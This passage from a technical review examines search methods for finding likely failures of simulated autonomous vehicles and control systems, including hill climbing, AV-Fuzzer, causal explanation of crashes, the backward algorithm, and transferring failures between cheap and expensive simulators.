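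The tester can avoid some of this waste. In the crosswalk study, p does not depend on the state of the simulation, so the tester can calculate how likely a proposal is before simulating it. Once the search has found a failure, it can discard every proposal that isn't more likely than that failure and simulate only the rest. This doesn't help when the search has found only a near miss, because the tester must then simulate a proposal to learn whether it comes closer to failing.

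Changing fewer numbers works better. If the tester perturbs only the ten large errors, the cost rises by 0.05 on average instead of 1.5, and about 47% of proposals lower it. But the tester has to know which numbers to perturb. A search that picks ten of the 300 at random will miss all ten large errors 71% of the time.

The tester can also shrink every number towards its mean while perturbing it. Multiplying all 300 numbers by 0.95 and then adding the same noise gives an average cost of 19.55, slightly below the seed's 20. As the search lowers the cost, the tester must shrink the numbers more or add less noise to keep the average below the seed's cost. With the same noise, a 4% shrinkage keeps the average cost at 20, but keeping it at 11.25 takes 7%. Shrinking without noise always lowers the cost, but it tries only scaled-down copies of the seed.

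Finally, the tester can describe the whole disturbance with fewer numbers. If each error lasts for ten steps, the 300 numbers become 30. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the throttle and brake of the competition's transmission model with ten numbers in total. Longer errors are also more like real sensor faults, but the search can no longer find failures that depend on a quick change. Corso and colleagues describe a method in which an outer search picks the length of the list and an inner search finds the best disturbances for that length.

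### Where to make changes, and how large

An early change has more time to take effect. If the tester increases the pedestrian's acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared for one step of a tenth of a second, the pedestrian's speed rises by a centimetre per second. Half a second into a five-second scenario, this change shifts the pedestrian's final position by 4.5 centimetres, compared with half a centimetre if it comes half a second before the end. An early change may also make the car brake sooner while the later disturbances stay the same, so an error that caused the collision may now come at a harmless moment. It therefore makes sense to change early steps by less than late ones. The next section describes a learned policy that can adapt later disturbances to the new situation.

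Disturbances at some steps of a trajectory have no effect on its robustness value. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a monitor that returns both this value and its "critical time", the moment in the rollout that determined the value. If a car and a pedestrian come closest at step 38, disturbances after step 38 had no effect on that distance, so the search should usually change earlier steps to turn the near miss into a collision.

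If the changes are too large, most proposals no longer end in a collision, and if they are too small, the search accepts many proposals but barely improves. Corso and colleagues report that testers commonly draw changes from a bell curve and adjust its width according to the share of proposals accepted. A tester might widen the curve when most proposals are accepted and narrow it when almost none are.

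Limits on the disturbances complicate this, because a random change may push a number out of its permitted range. The hit-and-run method picks a random direction, calculates how far it can move before breaking a limit, and draws a distance within that range. But a single number close to its limit can restrict the change to all the others. A later version avoids this by drawing a separate distance for each number.

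The number of consecutive rejections that ends a search should depend on how likely a proposal is to be an improvement. If one proposal in 100 is an improvement, a search that stops after 50 consecutive rejections will give up too early 60% of the time. After 300 consecutive rejections, the tester can be roughly 95% confident that the chance of an improvement is below 1%, by the 3/N rule. In the truck simulator, those 300 simulations would take almost four hours. The 1% bound applies only to the kind of change the search was making, and smaller or more selective changes might still succeed.

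If the simulator is flaky, each improvement is also worth rerunning before it is accepted, because a single chance collision can become the basis for every later proposal.

### Getting past a local optimum

A local optimum is a trajectory that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Suppose a sensor error causes the collision in the seed trajectory, while a slightly faster pedestrian would cause a more likely collision. With half the error and half the extra speed, the car stops in time. Hill climbing rejects every harmless rollout once it has a failure, so it can't get from the first collision to the second in small steps.

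Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse rollout. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the search tries to reduce the distance from failure and returns the first failure it finds. It accepts a rollout that is further from failure by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). With β at 0.5 per metre, the search accepts a rollout that is two metres worse 37% of the time. With β at 5, it accepts about one such rollout in 22,000. A tester usually starts with a low β, so that the search can explore, and raises it until the search behaves like hill climbing. ATheNA, the competition tool with hand-written guidance, uses simulated annealing.

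Markov chain Monte Carlo uses nearly the same loop to sample failures instead of looking for the best one. Starting from a collision, it rejects every harmless rollout, accepts every more likely collision, and accepts a less likely one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. If a proposal raises the cost by 1.5, the search accepts it 22% of the time. Provided that each change is as likely as its reverse, and the search can get from any failure to any other, it eventually visits failures in proportion to their probability. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* uses this idea to find failures, with a random walk over the inputs guided by the robustness value.

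Such a sample looks very different from the most likely failure. With 300 numbers of standard deviation one, an ordinary rollout has a cost of about 150, because every sensor reading contains some error, and most failures in the sample will have a similar cost. The collision with a cost of 11.25 has perfect readings in all but ten steps, which makes it easy for an engineer to understand but unlike anything that would happen on a road. The sample is more realistic, but the random walk is still unlikely to cross a wide gap between two kinds of collision in a short run, so it may return only failures like the seed.

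Other methods keep a population of trajectories. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a group of trajectories from a bell curve, ranks them and moves the centre of the curve towards the best. It also stretches the curve in directions where changes have helped. If the collision requires the pedestrian to speed up while the position error grows, the curve gradually lengthens in that direction, and later proposals tend to change both together. To do this, the method has to estimate how much each number in the trajectory varies and how each pair varies together. For 300 numbers, that makes 45,150 estimates, so CMA-ES suits a short list of numbers better than a full record of sensor noise.

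A population can still converge on the wrong optimum. In *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) warns that this can happen with the cross-entropy method, which needs enough simulations to fit its distribution well. His variants of the method use every sample, including the poor ones, to build a fast-running approximation of the system, then test further candidates on it.

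### Starting again

Restarting is a simple way to escape a local optimum, and it works with any of these methods. If one start has a 20% chance of reaching a good failure, the chance that at least one of ten independent starts reaches one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Fourteen starts raise this to just over 95%. A single search with ten times the budget is better only if its chance of success exceeds 89%, which is unlikely if most of the extra simulations stay near one local optimum.

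The calculation holds only if the starts are independent. Ten slightly perturbed copies of one collision will probably lead to the same local optimum, so if the search from one copy fails, the others are likely to fail too. Seeds that show different kinds of failure make this less likely. With only one seed, the restarts need larger perturbations, and the further they move from the seed, the more the method resembles a whole-space search.

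### A genetic search with a local fuzzer

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines these ideas to test Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Its search controls the surrounding vehicles, which can change speed, change lane or stay in lane. It looks for rollouts in which Apollo causes a crash by failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or failing to give way.

The search minimises safety potential, which is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. If the road is clear for 30 metres and the car needs 40 to stop, the safety potential is −10 metres. The simulator measures this four times a second, and the lowest value determines the rollout's score.

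A genetic algorithm does the wide search. It keeps a population of scenarios, favours the more dangerous ones and produces new ones by mutation and crossover. With a probability of 0.3, mutation replaces one vehicle's manoeuvre at one moment with a random one. With a probability of 0.4, crossover swaps a vehicle in one scenario with a vehicle in another. Crossover may combine two moderately dangerous scenarios into one that ends in a crash, for example if one contributes a slow vehicle ahead and the other a vehicle that blocks the next lane.

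When the genetic algorithm finds a near miss, it pauses while a second routine, the local fuzzer, fills a new population with copies of the near miss and mutates them at twice the usual rate for five generations. If the local fuzzer finds a more dangerous version, that version replaces the near miss in the main population. The mutated copies are close to the original only in the sense that most of their manoeuvres are the same. A mutation can still replace gentle braking with a sudden lane change.

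If the score no longer beats its average over the last five generations, the search restarts. It generates 1,000 random scenarios, calculates where the manoeuvres would take the surrounding vehicles, and keeps the scenarios that differ most from everything tried before. This comparison avoids running 1,000 simulations, which at 3.6 minutes each would take 60 hours of computing per restart.

Li and colleagues gave each method ten hours on a motorway and ten in a city, or about 330 simulations in total.

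| Method | Crashes on the motorway, 10 hours | Crashes in the city, 10 hours | Kinds of crash found in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| AST with reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The number of crashes is weaker evidence than it seems. If AV-Fuzzer and AST found crashes at the same rate and the crashes were independent, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would occur about one time in ten. The crashes probably aren't independent, because a local search produces related ones, and this makes an uneven split more likely. The number of kinds of crash is stronger evidence, although the researchers sorted the crashes themselves. AV-Fuzzer found all five kinds in the first 20 hours. In one kind, a car overtakes Apollo and cuts in, and Apollo hits it from behind. Li and colleagues point out a similar crash that Pony.ai reported in California.

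AV-Fuzzer found another 46 crashes in the next 180 hours, all of the same five kinds. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search was saturated. Apollo may have had only five kinds of failure on these two roads, or the search may have been able to find only five.

It is also difficult to tell how much the local fuzzer contributed. The genetic algorithm passed it five near misses on the motorway and eight in the city, the same as the numbers of crashes, so each near miss probably led to one crash. Li and colleagues report that the average time per crash fell by a factor of 1.8 when they removed the local fuzzer, but they evidently meant that it rose, since they give this result as a reason for AV-Fuzzer's success. AV-Fuzzer does not use a probability model p, so the crashes it finds may depend on very rare driving.

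### Choosing what to climb

A hill-climbing search can also stall when a requirement combines quantities with very different scales, because the score then does not reflect progress. One of the competition's requirements is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. To violate it, the search has to keep the engine slow while making the car go fast.

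The usual robustness value for such a requirement is the larger of how far the engine went above 3,000 and how far the car stayed below 35. If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car reaches 20, these numbers are 400 and 15, so the robustness value is 400. If a new input raises the car's speed to 30 without changing the engine's peak, the second number falls to 5, but the robustness value is still 400, so hill climbing cannot detect this progress.

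ForeSee, one of the competition tools, handles this by choosing which part of the requirement to work on. Khandait and colleagues explain that its score combines a numerical measure for selected parts with a true-or-false check, which avoids comparing engine revolutions with the car's speed. A tree search follows the structure of the requirement and selects a sequence of parts. At the end of each branch, CMA-ES runs for ten generations, searching for a violation of the selected parts, and the tree search uses the result to decide which branch to try next. If the search makes no progress on the engine speed, it can switch to the car's speed.

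Several of ForeSee's developers had already combined the two methods in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018), where tree search in an upper layer directs hill climbing in a lower one. Both tools use the tree to decide where to search and hill climbing to improve the inputs there, so neither depends on a single starting point.

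### Proposals from a language model

GLLMPro replaces random changes with a language model's suggestions. Its prompt contains the requirement, the permitted inputs, and the earlier tests with their robustness values. The model, a version of GPT-5, returns up to eight new inputs at a time. The tool discards any that are malformed, break a limit or repeat an earlier test. It then simulates the rest and adds the results to the next prompt.

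The model is free to search locally or widely in this loop, so the tool records a short reason for each proposal and "lineage anchors", which name the earlier tests it builds on. After a run, the tester can draw the proposals as family trees. A long chain suggests the model kept refining one promising test, while many separate trees suggest it kept trying new regions.

These links depend on the model's descriptions of its own proposals, which may be wrong. A proposal's description may list an earlier test as its anchor even though the two differ in every number. The tester can check by measuring the distance between the two inputs. The record is also useless when the first simulation already succeeds, as it did on AT1.

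### Finding the parts that matter

Hill climbing is much more efficient when the tester knows which parts of a failure to change. Several papers from 2026 use causal analysis to look for these parts. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. They looked for the smallest set of obstacles that still makes the car hit the same obstacle when all the others are removed. If the car could hit any obstacle, the method might explain a different crash further along the track.

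The most thorough method tries every subset of the obstacles that the car observed before the crash. The faster method works in three stages:

- It removes random groups of obstacles and notes which removals prevent the crash. An obstacle gets a high score if removing it, alone or with only a few others, is enough.
- It puts the obstacles back on an empty track in order of their scores until the crash recurs.
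- It tests the subsets of this group to find the smallest one that suffices.

In the crashes with 15 obstacles, a median of three obstacles was enough to reproduce the crash. The thorough method took a median of 1,152 simulations. The faster method took 399 when it used 200 of them in the first stage, but 1,261 when it used only 100. Fewer samples made the scores less accurate, so the second stage put back more obstacles and left more subsets to test. These medians come from only eight crashes, so the best number of samples could easily differ on another track.

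Scoring obstacles by removing them makes a drastic change and may give several the same score. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) instead move the obstacles by random amounts, much as hill climbing does. An obstacle's score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that prevents the crash. In one example, removing any one of five obstacles prevented the crash, so the old method gave all five a score of 1. The new method scored them 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36, with the three highest scores going to the three obstacles that were enough to cause the crash. The smallest change that prevented the crash was 0.11 for the highest-scoring obstacle and 1.78 for the lowest. On tracks with 10 to 14 obstacles, the new ranking led to an explanation in fewer simulations than the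 old one.

A tester could apply the same idea to sensor noise by setting the error at some steps to zero. The ten errors in the collision have 1,024 subsets, few enough to try them all in a fast simulator. If five errors are enough to cause the collision, the cost falls from 20 to 10, and the tester can then concentrate hill climbing on those five.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* provides some evidence that concentrating changes in this way helps, although it aimed to avoid a crash rather than make one more likely. The method used a third of its simulations to find small groups of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash, then moved only those obstacles. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, it found safe scenes at an average distance of 0.42 from the original. Random changes to the whole scene, with the same total of 400 simulations,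 found safe scenes at a distance of 1.03.

Removing an obstacle that helps cause a crash does not always prevent the crash. In another example from the same study, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. The car therefore still crashes if only obstacle 3 is removed, but not if 1 and 3 are both removed. An engineer who had found only the first group might remove obstacle 3, see the car crash anyway, and wrongly conclude that it played no part.

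To find more failures of the same kind, the researchers suggest keeping a sufficient group of obstacles in place and varying everything else. This is a local search with a useful definition of "near", since the new scenes share the obstacles that caused the crash even though they may look quite different. It doesn't guarantee another crash. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause one when the rest of the track is empty, but a new obstacle before them could send the car along another path, so the tester still has to simulate every new scene.

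## Training a search policy backwards along a failure

Hill climbing edits a fixed list of disturbances, so changing an early one can leave the later ones badly timed. A policy instead chooses each disturbance in response to the rollout so far. But an untrained policy rarely causes a failure, so it has little to learn from. The backward algorithm avoids this by starting training a few steps before a known failure.

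### Learning a game from its last move

The method comes from research on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a skull to reach the first key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one successful game, called the demonstration, and trained a neural network on it in four steps:

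1. Place the player in a state close to the end of the demonstration.
2. Let the network play from there many times, and improve it by ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. When at least 20% of the attempts equal or beat the demonstration's score for the rest of the game, move the starting point slightly earlier.
4. Repeat until the network plays the whole game from the beginning.

At first the player stands right in front of the key and needs only one jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, and later still in front of the skull. By then the network has already learned to climb the ladder and take the key, so it only has to learn the jump over the skull.

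The demonstration supplies only the starting points and the score to match, so the network can earn that score in any way. Salimans and Chen ran 1,024 games in parallel and started each at a slightly different point, so that the network practised on a range of situations. Because the network has a memory, they began each attempt by replaying the moments just before its starting point, and they excluded those moments from the training data.

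### Many short problems instead of one long one

A toy problem shows why this order of training saves so much time. An agent walks along a cliff with N positions. At each position, one of two moves takes it forward and the other sends it over the edge. It receives a reward only if it reaches the end. An agent that chooses at random completes a 50-position walk about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

With a demonstration, the agent starts one position from the end and learns the last move almost immediately. It then starts two positions from the end, where it has only one new move to learn. There are N moves to learn, and each takes on the order of N steps because the agent also has to repeat the moves it already knows. The total grows with N², which is 2,500 for 50 positions. Salimans and Chen measured this growth in simulations with 20 random seeds. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single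 demonstration* (2018), the earlier announcement of the work, gave the time as proportional to N, which is true of the number of starting points but not of the number of steps.

The comparison favours the backward algorithm less in failure search. The cliff has only one successful sequence of moves, whereas many sequences of disturbances may lead to a collision, so random search has a better chance. The N² figure also excludes the work of obtaining the demonstration. Salimans and Chen recorded theirs by playing the game themselves, but a tester may need a long whole-space search to find a first failure. By then the hardest exploration is over, and the remaining task is to find a more likely failure. The cliff problem is no test of how well the backward algorithm does this, because the problem has only one solution, which can't be improved.

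### How the policy improves on the failure

In AST, the demonstration is usually a failure that an earlier search found. The search policy matches it by causing a failure with at least as high a total reward, which in AST means the failure is at least as likely.

In the 50-step collision from the hill-climbing example, ten sensor errors of 2.0 gave a −log p of 20. Suppose the errors occur at steps 31 to 40. While the starting point is later than step 40, the car is already too close to stop, and the policy learns to leave everything at its most likely value. When the starting point reaches step 36, each rollout replays the first 35 steps, including five of the errors, which contribute 10 to −log p. The policy now has to keep the sensor readings wrong for another half second. Suppose one attempt uses five errors of 1.6 instead of 2.0, and the car still hits the pedestrian. Those errors add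 6.4, for a total of 16.4, so the new collision is about 37 times more likely than the demonstration. The next update makes errors of that size more common, and training from earlier starting points builds on them.

The policy tries such variations because it draws each disturbance from a bell curve instead of always choosing the centre. Koren and colleagues (2021) explain that this randomness lets it depart from the demonstration. Variation also adds a smaller penalty when the policy starts near the end of a rollout. From step 36 it controls 90 numbers, and if each varies by 0.1 around its centre, the penalty rises by 0.45 on average, compared with 1.5 when all 300 vary.

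Once training starts at step 30, the same randomness means the policy almost never reaches step 36 in exactly the state it practised from, so it has to cope with similar states. Salimans and Chen's network did this well in *Montezuma's Revenge*, scoring 74,500 against the demonstration's 71,500. It did so partly by collecting more diamonds and partly by waiting for a key to reappear, which the researchers hadn't known was possible. In *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*, they could not find settings that worked for the whole demonstration. The network makes too many mistakes to finish a long game if there is too much randomness, and stops trying alternatives if there is too little.

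Koren and Kochenderfer call this phase a hill-climbing step because it starts from a failure and looks nearby for a more likely one. In games, *Go-Explore* (2019) uses the backward algorithm to handle variation instead. The first phase of its method produces a fixed list of moves, which stops working as soon as the game varies, and the backward algorithm is the second phase, which turns that list into a policy that can handle the changes. A tester with a deterministic simulator can replay the list, so the second phase is useful to them only if it finds a better failure.

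Like any hill climber, the policy can get stuck at a local optimum. A more likely kind of collision may require changes from step 5 onwards, but the policy doesn't control those steps until late in training. By then it has learned to mislead the car's sensors and is unlikely to try a different way of causing a crash.

### When to move the starting point

The rule for moving the starting point affects how much the policy learns at each stage. Koren's thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, introduced the AST Toolbox, an open-source package that includes the algorithm. The package's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm* moves the starting point back one step as soon as one rollout in a batch matches the demonstration, whereas Salimans and Chen required a fifth of the rollouts to match it.

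Suppose a batch contains 5,000 newly simulated steps and the starting point is ten steps from the end, which gives 500 rollouts. If the policy matches the demonstration in only 1% of rollouts, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 does, and the program then moves to the next starting point. The low success rate matters less here because a tester needs only one good rollout. But the policy may reach the next starting point without having mastered the rest of the trajectory, and then it has more than one new step to learn.

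If no rollout matches, the program still moves the starting point back after a fixed number of batches, ten by default. It lowers this number when the tester sets a tight limit on total batches. With a limit of 100 batches and a 100-step failure, each starting point gets one batch, and the starting point reaches the beginning whether or not the policy has learned anything.

The program tracks both the best rollout from any starting point and the best from the beginning. A rollout that replays 40 disturbances from the demonstration and then adds ten new ones is a complete failure that an engineer can study, so a run that never succeeds from the beginning may still have improved on the demonstration.

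### Three crosswalks and three searches

Koren and Kochenderfer tested the method in 2020 on three versions of the crosswalk. The easy version included the distance term in the reward. The medium version left it out, and the hard version also doubled the number of steps to 100. Deep reinforcement learning, tree search and the first phase of go-explore each had 100 iterations to find a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer then ran the backward algorithm on every failure found.

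| Scenario | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-explore, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Found, then improved | Found, then improved | Found, then improved |
| Medium | Not found | Found, then improved | Found, then improved |
| Hard | Not found | Not found | Found, then improved |

The backward algorithm starts from a failure found by the whole-space search. In all six cases where that search found one, the backward algorithm produced a more likely failure. It could not run in the other three. In the hard scenario, only go-explore found a failure.

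Six improvements out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tester who keeps the original failure whenever the second phase finds nothing better can't end up worse off. The size of the improvements and the computation they took are more informative. Koren and Kochenderfer used batches of 500 in the first phase and 5,000 in the second. Figures in the 2021 paper imply that these numbers count simulation steps. If so, the 100 iterations of the first phase took 50,000 steps, and the backward algorithm used as many in ten batches. With those extra steps, the first-phase searches might also have found likelier failures. Koren and colleagues later counted simulation steps instead of iterations, which makes such a difference visible.

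Some of the improvement may also have been easy to obtain. Go-explore's first phase draws disturbances uniformly at random, so its failures contain many large disturbances that didn't contribute to the collision. Setting those to zero would make the failure much more likely without changing how it happens. Without a comparison against this simple step, we can't tell how much the trained policy added.

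The paper also gives conflicting values for the weight of the distance term. The conflict affects only the easy scenario, but that is the only one in which all three searches found a failure. Anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which value produced the published results.

### Does it converge more consistently?

Koren and Kochenderfer argue that searching near a known failure should converge more consistently than searching the whole space of disturbances. This is plausible because the region to search is smaller. The improvements are encouragingly consistent across searches and scenarios, but they report no repeated runs, so a tester can't tell whether a second run on the same scenario would find an equally likely failure. Koren's thesis is more cautious than the paper, claiming that the backward algorithm "can often be used to improve" the likelihood of failures.

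Evidence from games suggests the algorithm can be quite inconsistent. OpenAI reported "substantial random variation from run to run" in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with some runs failing to converge. Salimans and Chen couldn't measure this variation because a single run used 128 graphics processors for two weeks. Their demonstration lasted about 15 minutes (54,000 frames), so a 50-step crosswalk failure may well be easier to learn from.

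*Go-Explore* did repeat its runs. When the algorithm learned from one demonstration of the game's first level, only 40% of attempts succeeded. When it learned from ten at once, all five runs succeeded. Five successes in a row would have a probability of about 1% if the success rate were still 40%, so the extra demonstrations almost certainly helped. But five runs are too few to show that the new version is reliable, because they are also compatible with a true success rate of 48%.

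Producing the ten demonstrations took nearly five times as much computation as a second-phase run. The researchers made 100 first-phase runs of 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 solved the first level, so each usable demonstration took about 2.1 billion frames and ten took about 21 billion. A second-phase run took 4.35 billion. The researchers were surprised that the second phase needed more computation than the first, but they were comparing it with a single first-phase run. A tester who wants ten seed failures for consistency would have to calculate the computation for all ten in the same way.

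The largest set of repeated runs comes from a simulated robot arm. In *First return, then explore* (2020), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues rewarded the arm only when it put an object on a particular shelf. There were four possible shelves, two of them behind latched doors. They ran the backward algorithm 50 times per shelf, with ten demonstrations per run, and counted a run as successful if the arm kept a success rate above 98.5% for 150 training iterations. Of the 200 runs, 198 succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate between about 96% and 99.9%.

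Ecoffet and colleagues also trained the arm without demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned no reward in 20 runs of a billion frames. Another 40 runs gave the arm a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations but still found no reward in 2 billion frames each, which was longer than any successful run of the two-phase method. More simulation therefore doesn't explain the backward algorithm's success.

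This is good evidence that demonstrations help when a search from scratch finds nothing. It doesn't show whether they help a tester who already has one failure, because none of the comparison runs reached a first success. The arm also had to succeed almost every time, while a tester wants one very likely failure. A policy that causes a collision on every attempt may still cause an improbable collision.

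Ecoffet and colleagues applied both phases to 11 Atari games. The second phase raised the average score in seven, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three, including *Gravitar*, where it fell from 13,385 to 7,588. The games included random variation only in the second phase, which probably explains part of the loss. The policy would not face that difficulty in a deterministic crosswalk scenario unless the simulator were flaky.

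### A fairer comparison

To test the claim about consistency, a tester would start with a whole-space search and save its state when it finds a failure. From there the tester would run three searches with the same number of additional simulation steps:

- the backward algorithm, starting from the failure;
- the original whole-space search, continuing from where it stopped;
- hill climbing on the list of disturbances, including attempts to set some of them to zero.

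The continued search is the most important control because it shows what the extra steps would have achieved without the restriction to one neighbourhood. The comparison with hill climbing shows whether training a policy is worth the extra effort.

The tester then repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the first failure, with a new random seed each time. Running the backward algorithm 40 times from one failure isn't enough, because runs that start from the same failure would probably give similar results, and a different failure might have led to much better or worse ones. The tester also counts first-phase runs that find no failure.

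For each search, the tester records how many runs reach a chosen log-probability and how widely the final values vary. Each search needs about 40 runs to give the tester an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 80%. At 500,000 additional steps per run, the three searches would take 60 million steps in total. That is feasible in the crosswalk simulator, where tree search used hundreds of millions of steps in the 2019 study.

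Even if the backward algorithm is more consistent, the continued search may occasionally find a much more likely failure. In that case, a tester who can do ten runs should probably prefer the continued search, because only the best of the ten results matters.

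## Moving failures from a cheap simulator to an expensive one

The backward algorithm needs a known failure, but that failure can come from a different simulator. Many developers have both a low-fidelity simulator, which simplifies the sensors and the physics and takes little compute, and a high-fidelity one, which models them in detail and takes much more. In 2021, Koren and colleagues proposed first looking for a failure in the low-fidelity simulator, where a tester can run many more rollouts, and then looking for a similar failure in the high-fidelity one.

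### The procedure

1. Run adaptive stress testing with deep reinforcement learning in the cheap simulator until it finds a collision.
2. Convert the disturbances of that collision to the format of the expensive simulator, and run them there to record the states they lead to.
3. Train a policy backwards along this trajectory in the expensive simulator, beginning ten steps from the end. Whenever a batch of rollouts contains a failure, move the starting point back four steps.
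4. If a starting point uses up its allowance of batches without a failure, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the trajectory as spurious and try another one from the cheap simulator.

A spurious failure comes from the simulator's inaccuracy, not from the system under test. The tester allows five unsuccessful moves because the trajectory from the cheap simulator may not resemble any failure in the expensive one at first, and the policy sometimes needs more training to find a failure.

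The conversion depends on how the simulators differ. In the first of five case studies, the cheap simulator takes ten steps of half a second and the expensive one takes 50 steps of a tenth of a second, so Koren and colleagues repeated each disturbance five times. Repeating a disturbance changes its likelihood, although the pedestrian moves in the same way. If both simulators use the same bell curve at each step, a disturbance that adds 2 to −log p in the cheap simulator adds 10 in the expensive one.

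In the dynamics case, the cheap simulator rounds every state variable to one decimal place, as a stand-in for cruder physics. In the tracker case, it leaves out the filter that smooths the car's measurements of the pedestrian. The simulators differ most in the perception case, where the expensive one builds a map of the surroundings from 30 laser beams and the search controls a single error that shifts the beams' distance readings. The cheap simulator's four measurement errors have no equivalent there, so the researchers kept the pedestrian's movements and set the new error to zero. The last case uses DriveSim, Nvidia's industrial driving simulator.

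### Five case studies

The table gives the number of simulation steps each search took to find a failure. "Direct" means deep reinforcement learning in the expensive simulator with no seed trajectory. In the "policy loaded" column, the local search starts with the neural network trained in the cheap simulator instead of a new one.

| Difference between simulators | Direct search, expensive steps | Local search from scratch, expensive steps | Local search with policy loaded, expensive steps | Cheap steps |
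|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Dynamics | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Tracker | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |
| DriveSim | not run | 4,060 | not reported | 265,450 |

When started from scratch, local search needed 5% to 44% as many steps in the expensive simulator as direct search, and the collisions it found were more probable in all four comparisons. The DriveSim search took ten hours and shows that the method runs on an industrial simulator. No direct search was run there, so we can't tell whether the method saved any computation.

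Each figure comes from a single reported run. The first three cases appear to use the same expensive simulator with the same settings, so their direct searches are in effect three runs of one search. The direct searches took 44,800 to 46,800 steps, while the three local searches from scratch took 13,320 to 19,760. The advantage of local search is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

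Koren and colleagues ran the converted disturbances in the expensive simulator, but they don't report whether any of these replays already ended in a collision, which would have been simple to check. A replay takes only 50 steps, and rounding to one decimal place may change little. The driver is the modified Intelligent Driver Model in every case, even in DriveSim, so the results don't show how the method performs on a full driving system that rarely fails.

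Loading the policy worked very well in the dynamics and tracker cases, but in both it found a less likely collision than training from scratch did. Koren and colleagues also warn that in several other attempts a loaded policy found no failures, while one trained from scratch did. They suspect that the loaded network had already converged on one way of causing a crash and no longer varied its disturbances enough. They recommend loading the policy first and training from scratch if that fails.

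Whether this is good advice depends on how often loading works, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose a tester gives up on a loaded policy after 20,000 steps. With the tracker figures, trying the loaded policy first saves steps on average if it succeeds more than 56% of the time. With the time-step figures, where loading saves much less, the policy has to succeed more than 82% of the time.

### The break-even price

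The comparison so far ignores the cost of the cheap steps. The two-stage search pays only if a cheap step costs less than a certain share of an expensive one:

(direct steps − local steps) / cheap steps.

| Case | Break-even price, from scratch | Break-even price, policy loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 98% | 116% |
| Dynamics | 59% | 77% |
| Tracker | 23% | 38% |
| Perception | 129% | not possible |

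In the tracker case, training from scratch saved 26,200 steps in the slow simulator but used 112,000 in the fast one, so it reduces total compute only if a fast-simulator step takes less than 23% of the compute of a slow-simulator step. In the perception case, the method saves compute even if a step takes the same amount in both. In the time-step case, the simulators differ only in the length of a step, so each step presumably takes about the same compute. The two-stage search took 45,360 steps in total, slightly more than the 44,800 for direct search.

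The difference in running time between two simulators can be small. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested two driving systems in pairs of simulators and found that tests ran only 1.8 to 4 times faster in the faster simulator, so each took 25% to 56% as long as in the slower one. If the same ratios held for single steps, moving failures between simulators would save time at either ratio in the dynamics case, but in the tracker case it would take longer than searching from scratch.

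The gap is much wider for DriveSim, where 4,060 steps took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. If a direct search there had needed 44,800 steps, as in the simple crosswalk, it would have taken about four and a half days. The local search would then have saved about 100 hours. That is more than the time spent on the 265,450 steps in the crosswalk simulator if each took less than 1.4 seconds, and they almost certainly took far less.

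These figures also assume that the expensive simulator can load a saved state, or that the published counts include replayed steps, which Koren and colleagues don't specify. If neither is true and each batch holds 5,000 newly simulated steps, the tracker case would take about 65,000 steps instead of 18,600, more than the direct search took.

### The price of a spurious failure

Koren and colleagues argue that spurious failures take little computation to reject, because the first rollouts cover only the last few steps. But each batch appears to contain 5,000 steps however short its rollouts are, so five moves without a failure require at least 25,000 steps in the expensive simulator, more than any successful local search took.

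This can cancel the savings. If half of the cheap simulator's failures are spurious, the tester rejects on average one for each that leads to a real failure. The extra 25,000 steps would then use up nearly all of the 25,040 expensive steps saved in the time-step case and most of the 26,200 saved in the tracker case. Only the perception case, which saved 128,670 steps, would keep most of its savings. At DriveSim's speed, a single rejection would take more than two and a half days.

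Smaller batches would reduce this computation, but might lead the tester to give up on real failures. The tester can also first replay several failures from the cheap simulator in the expensive one, at 50 steps each, then start with one that ends in a collision or comes close.

### How often two simulators agree

Koren and colleagues hope that most failures in the expensive simulator also occur in the cheap one, but concede that some may have no close equivalent there.

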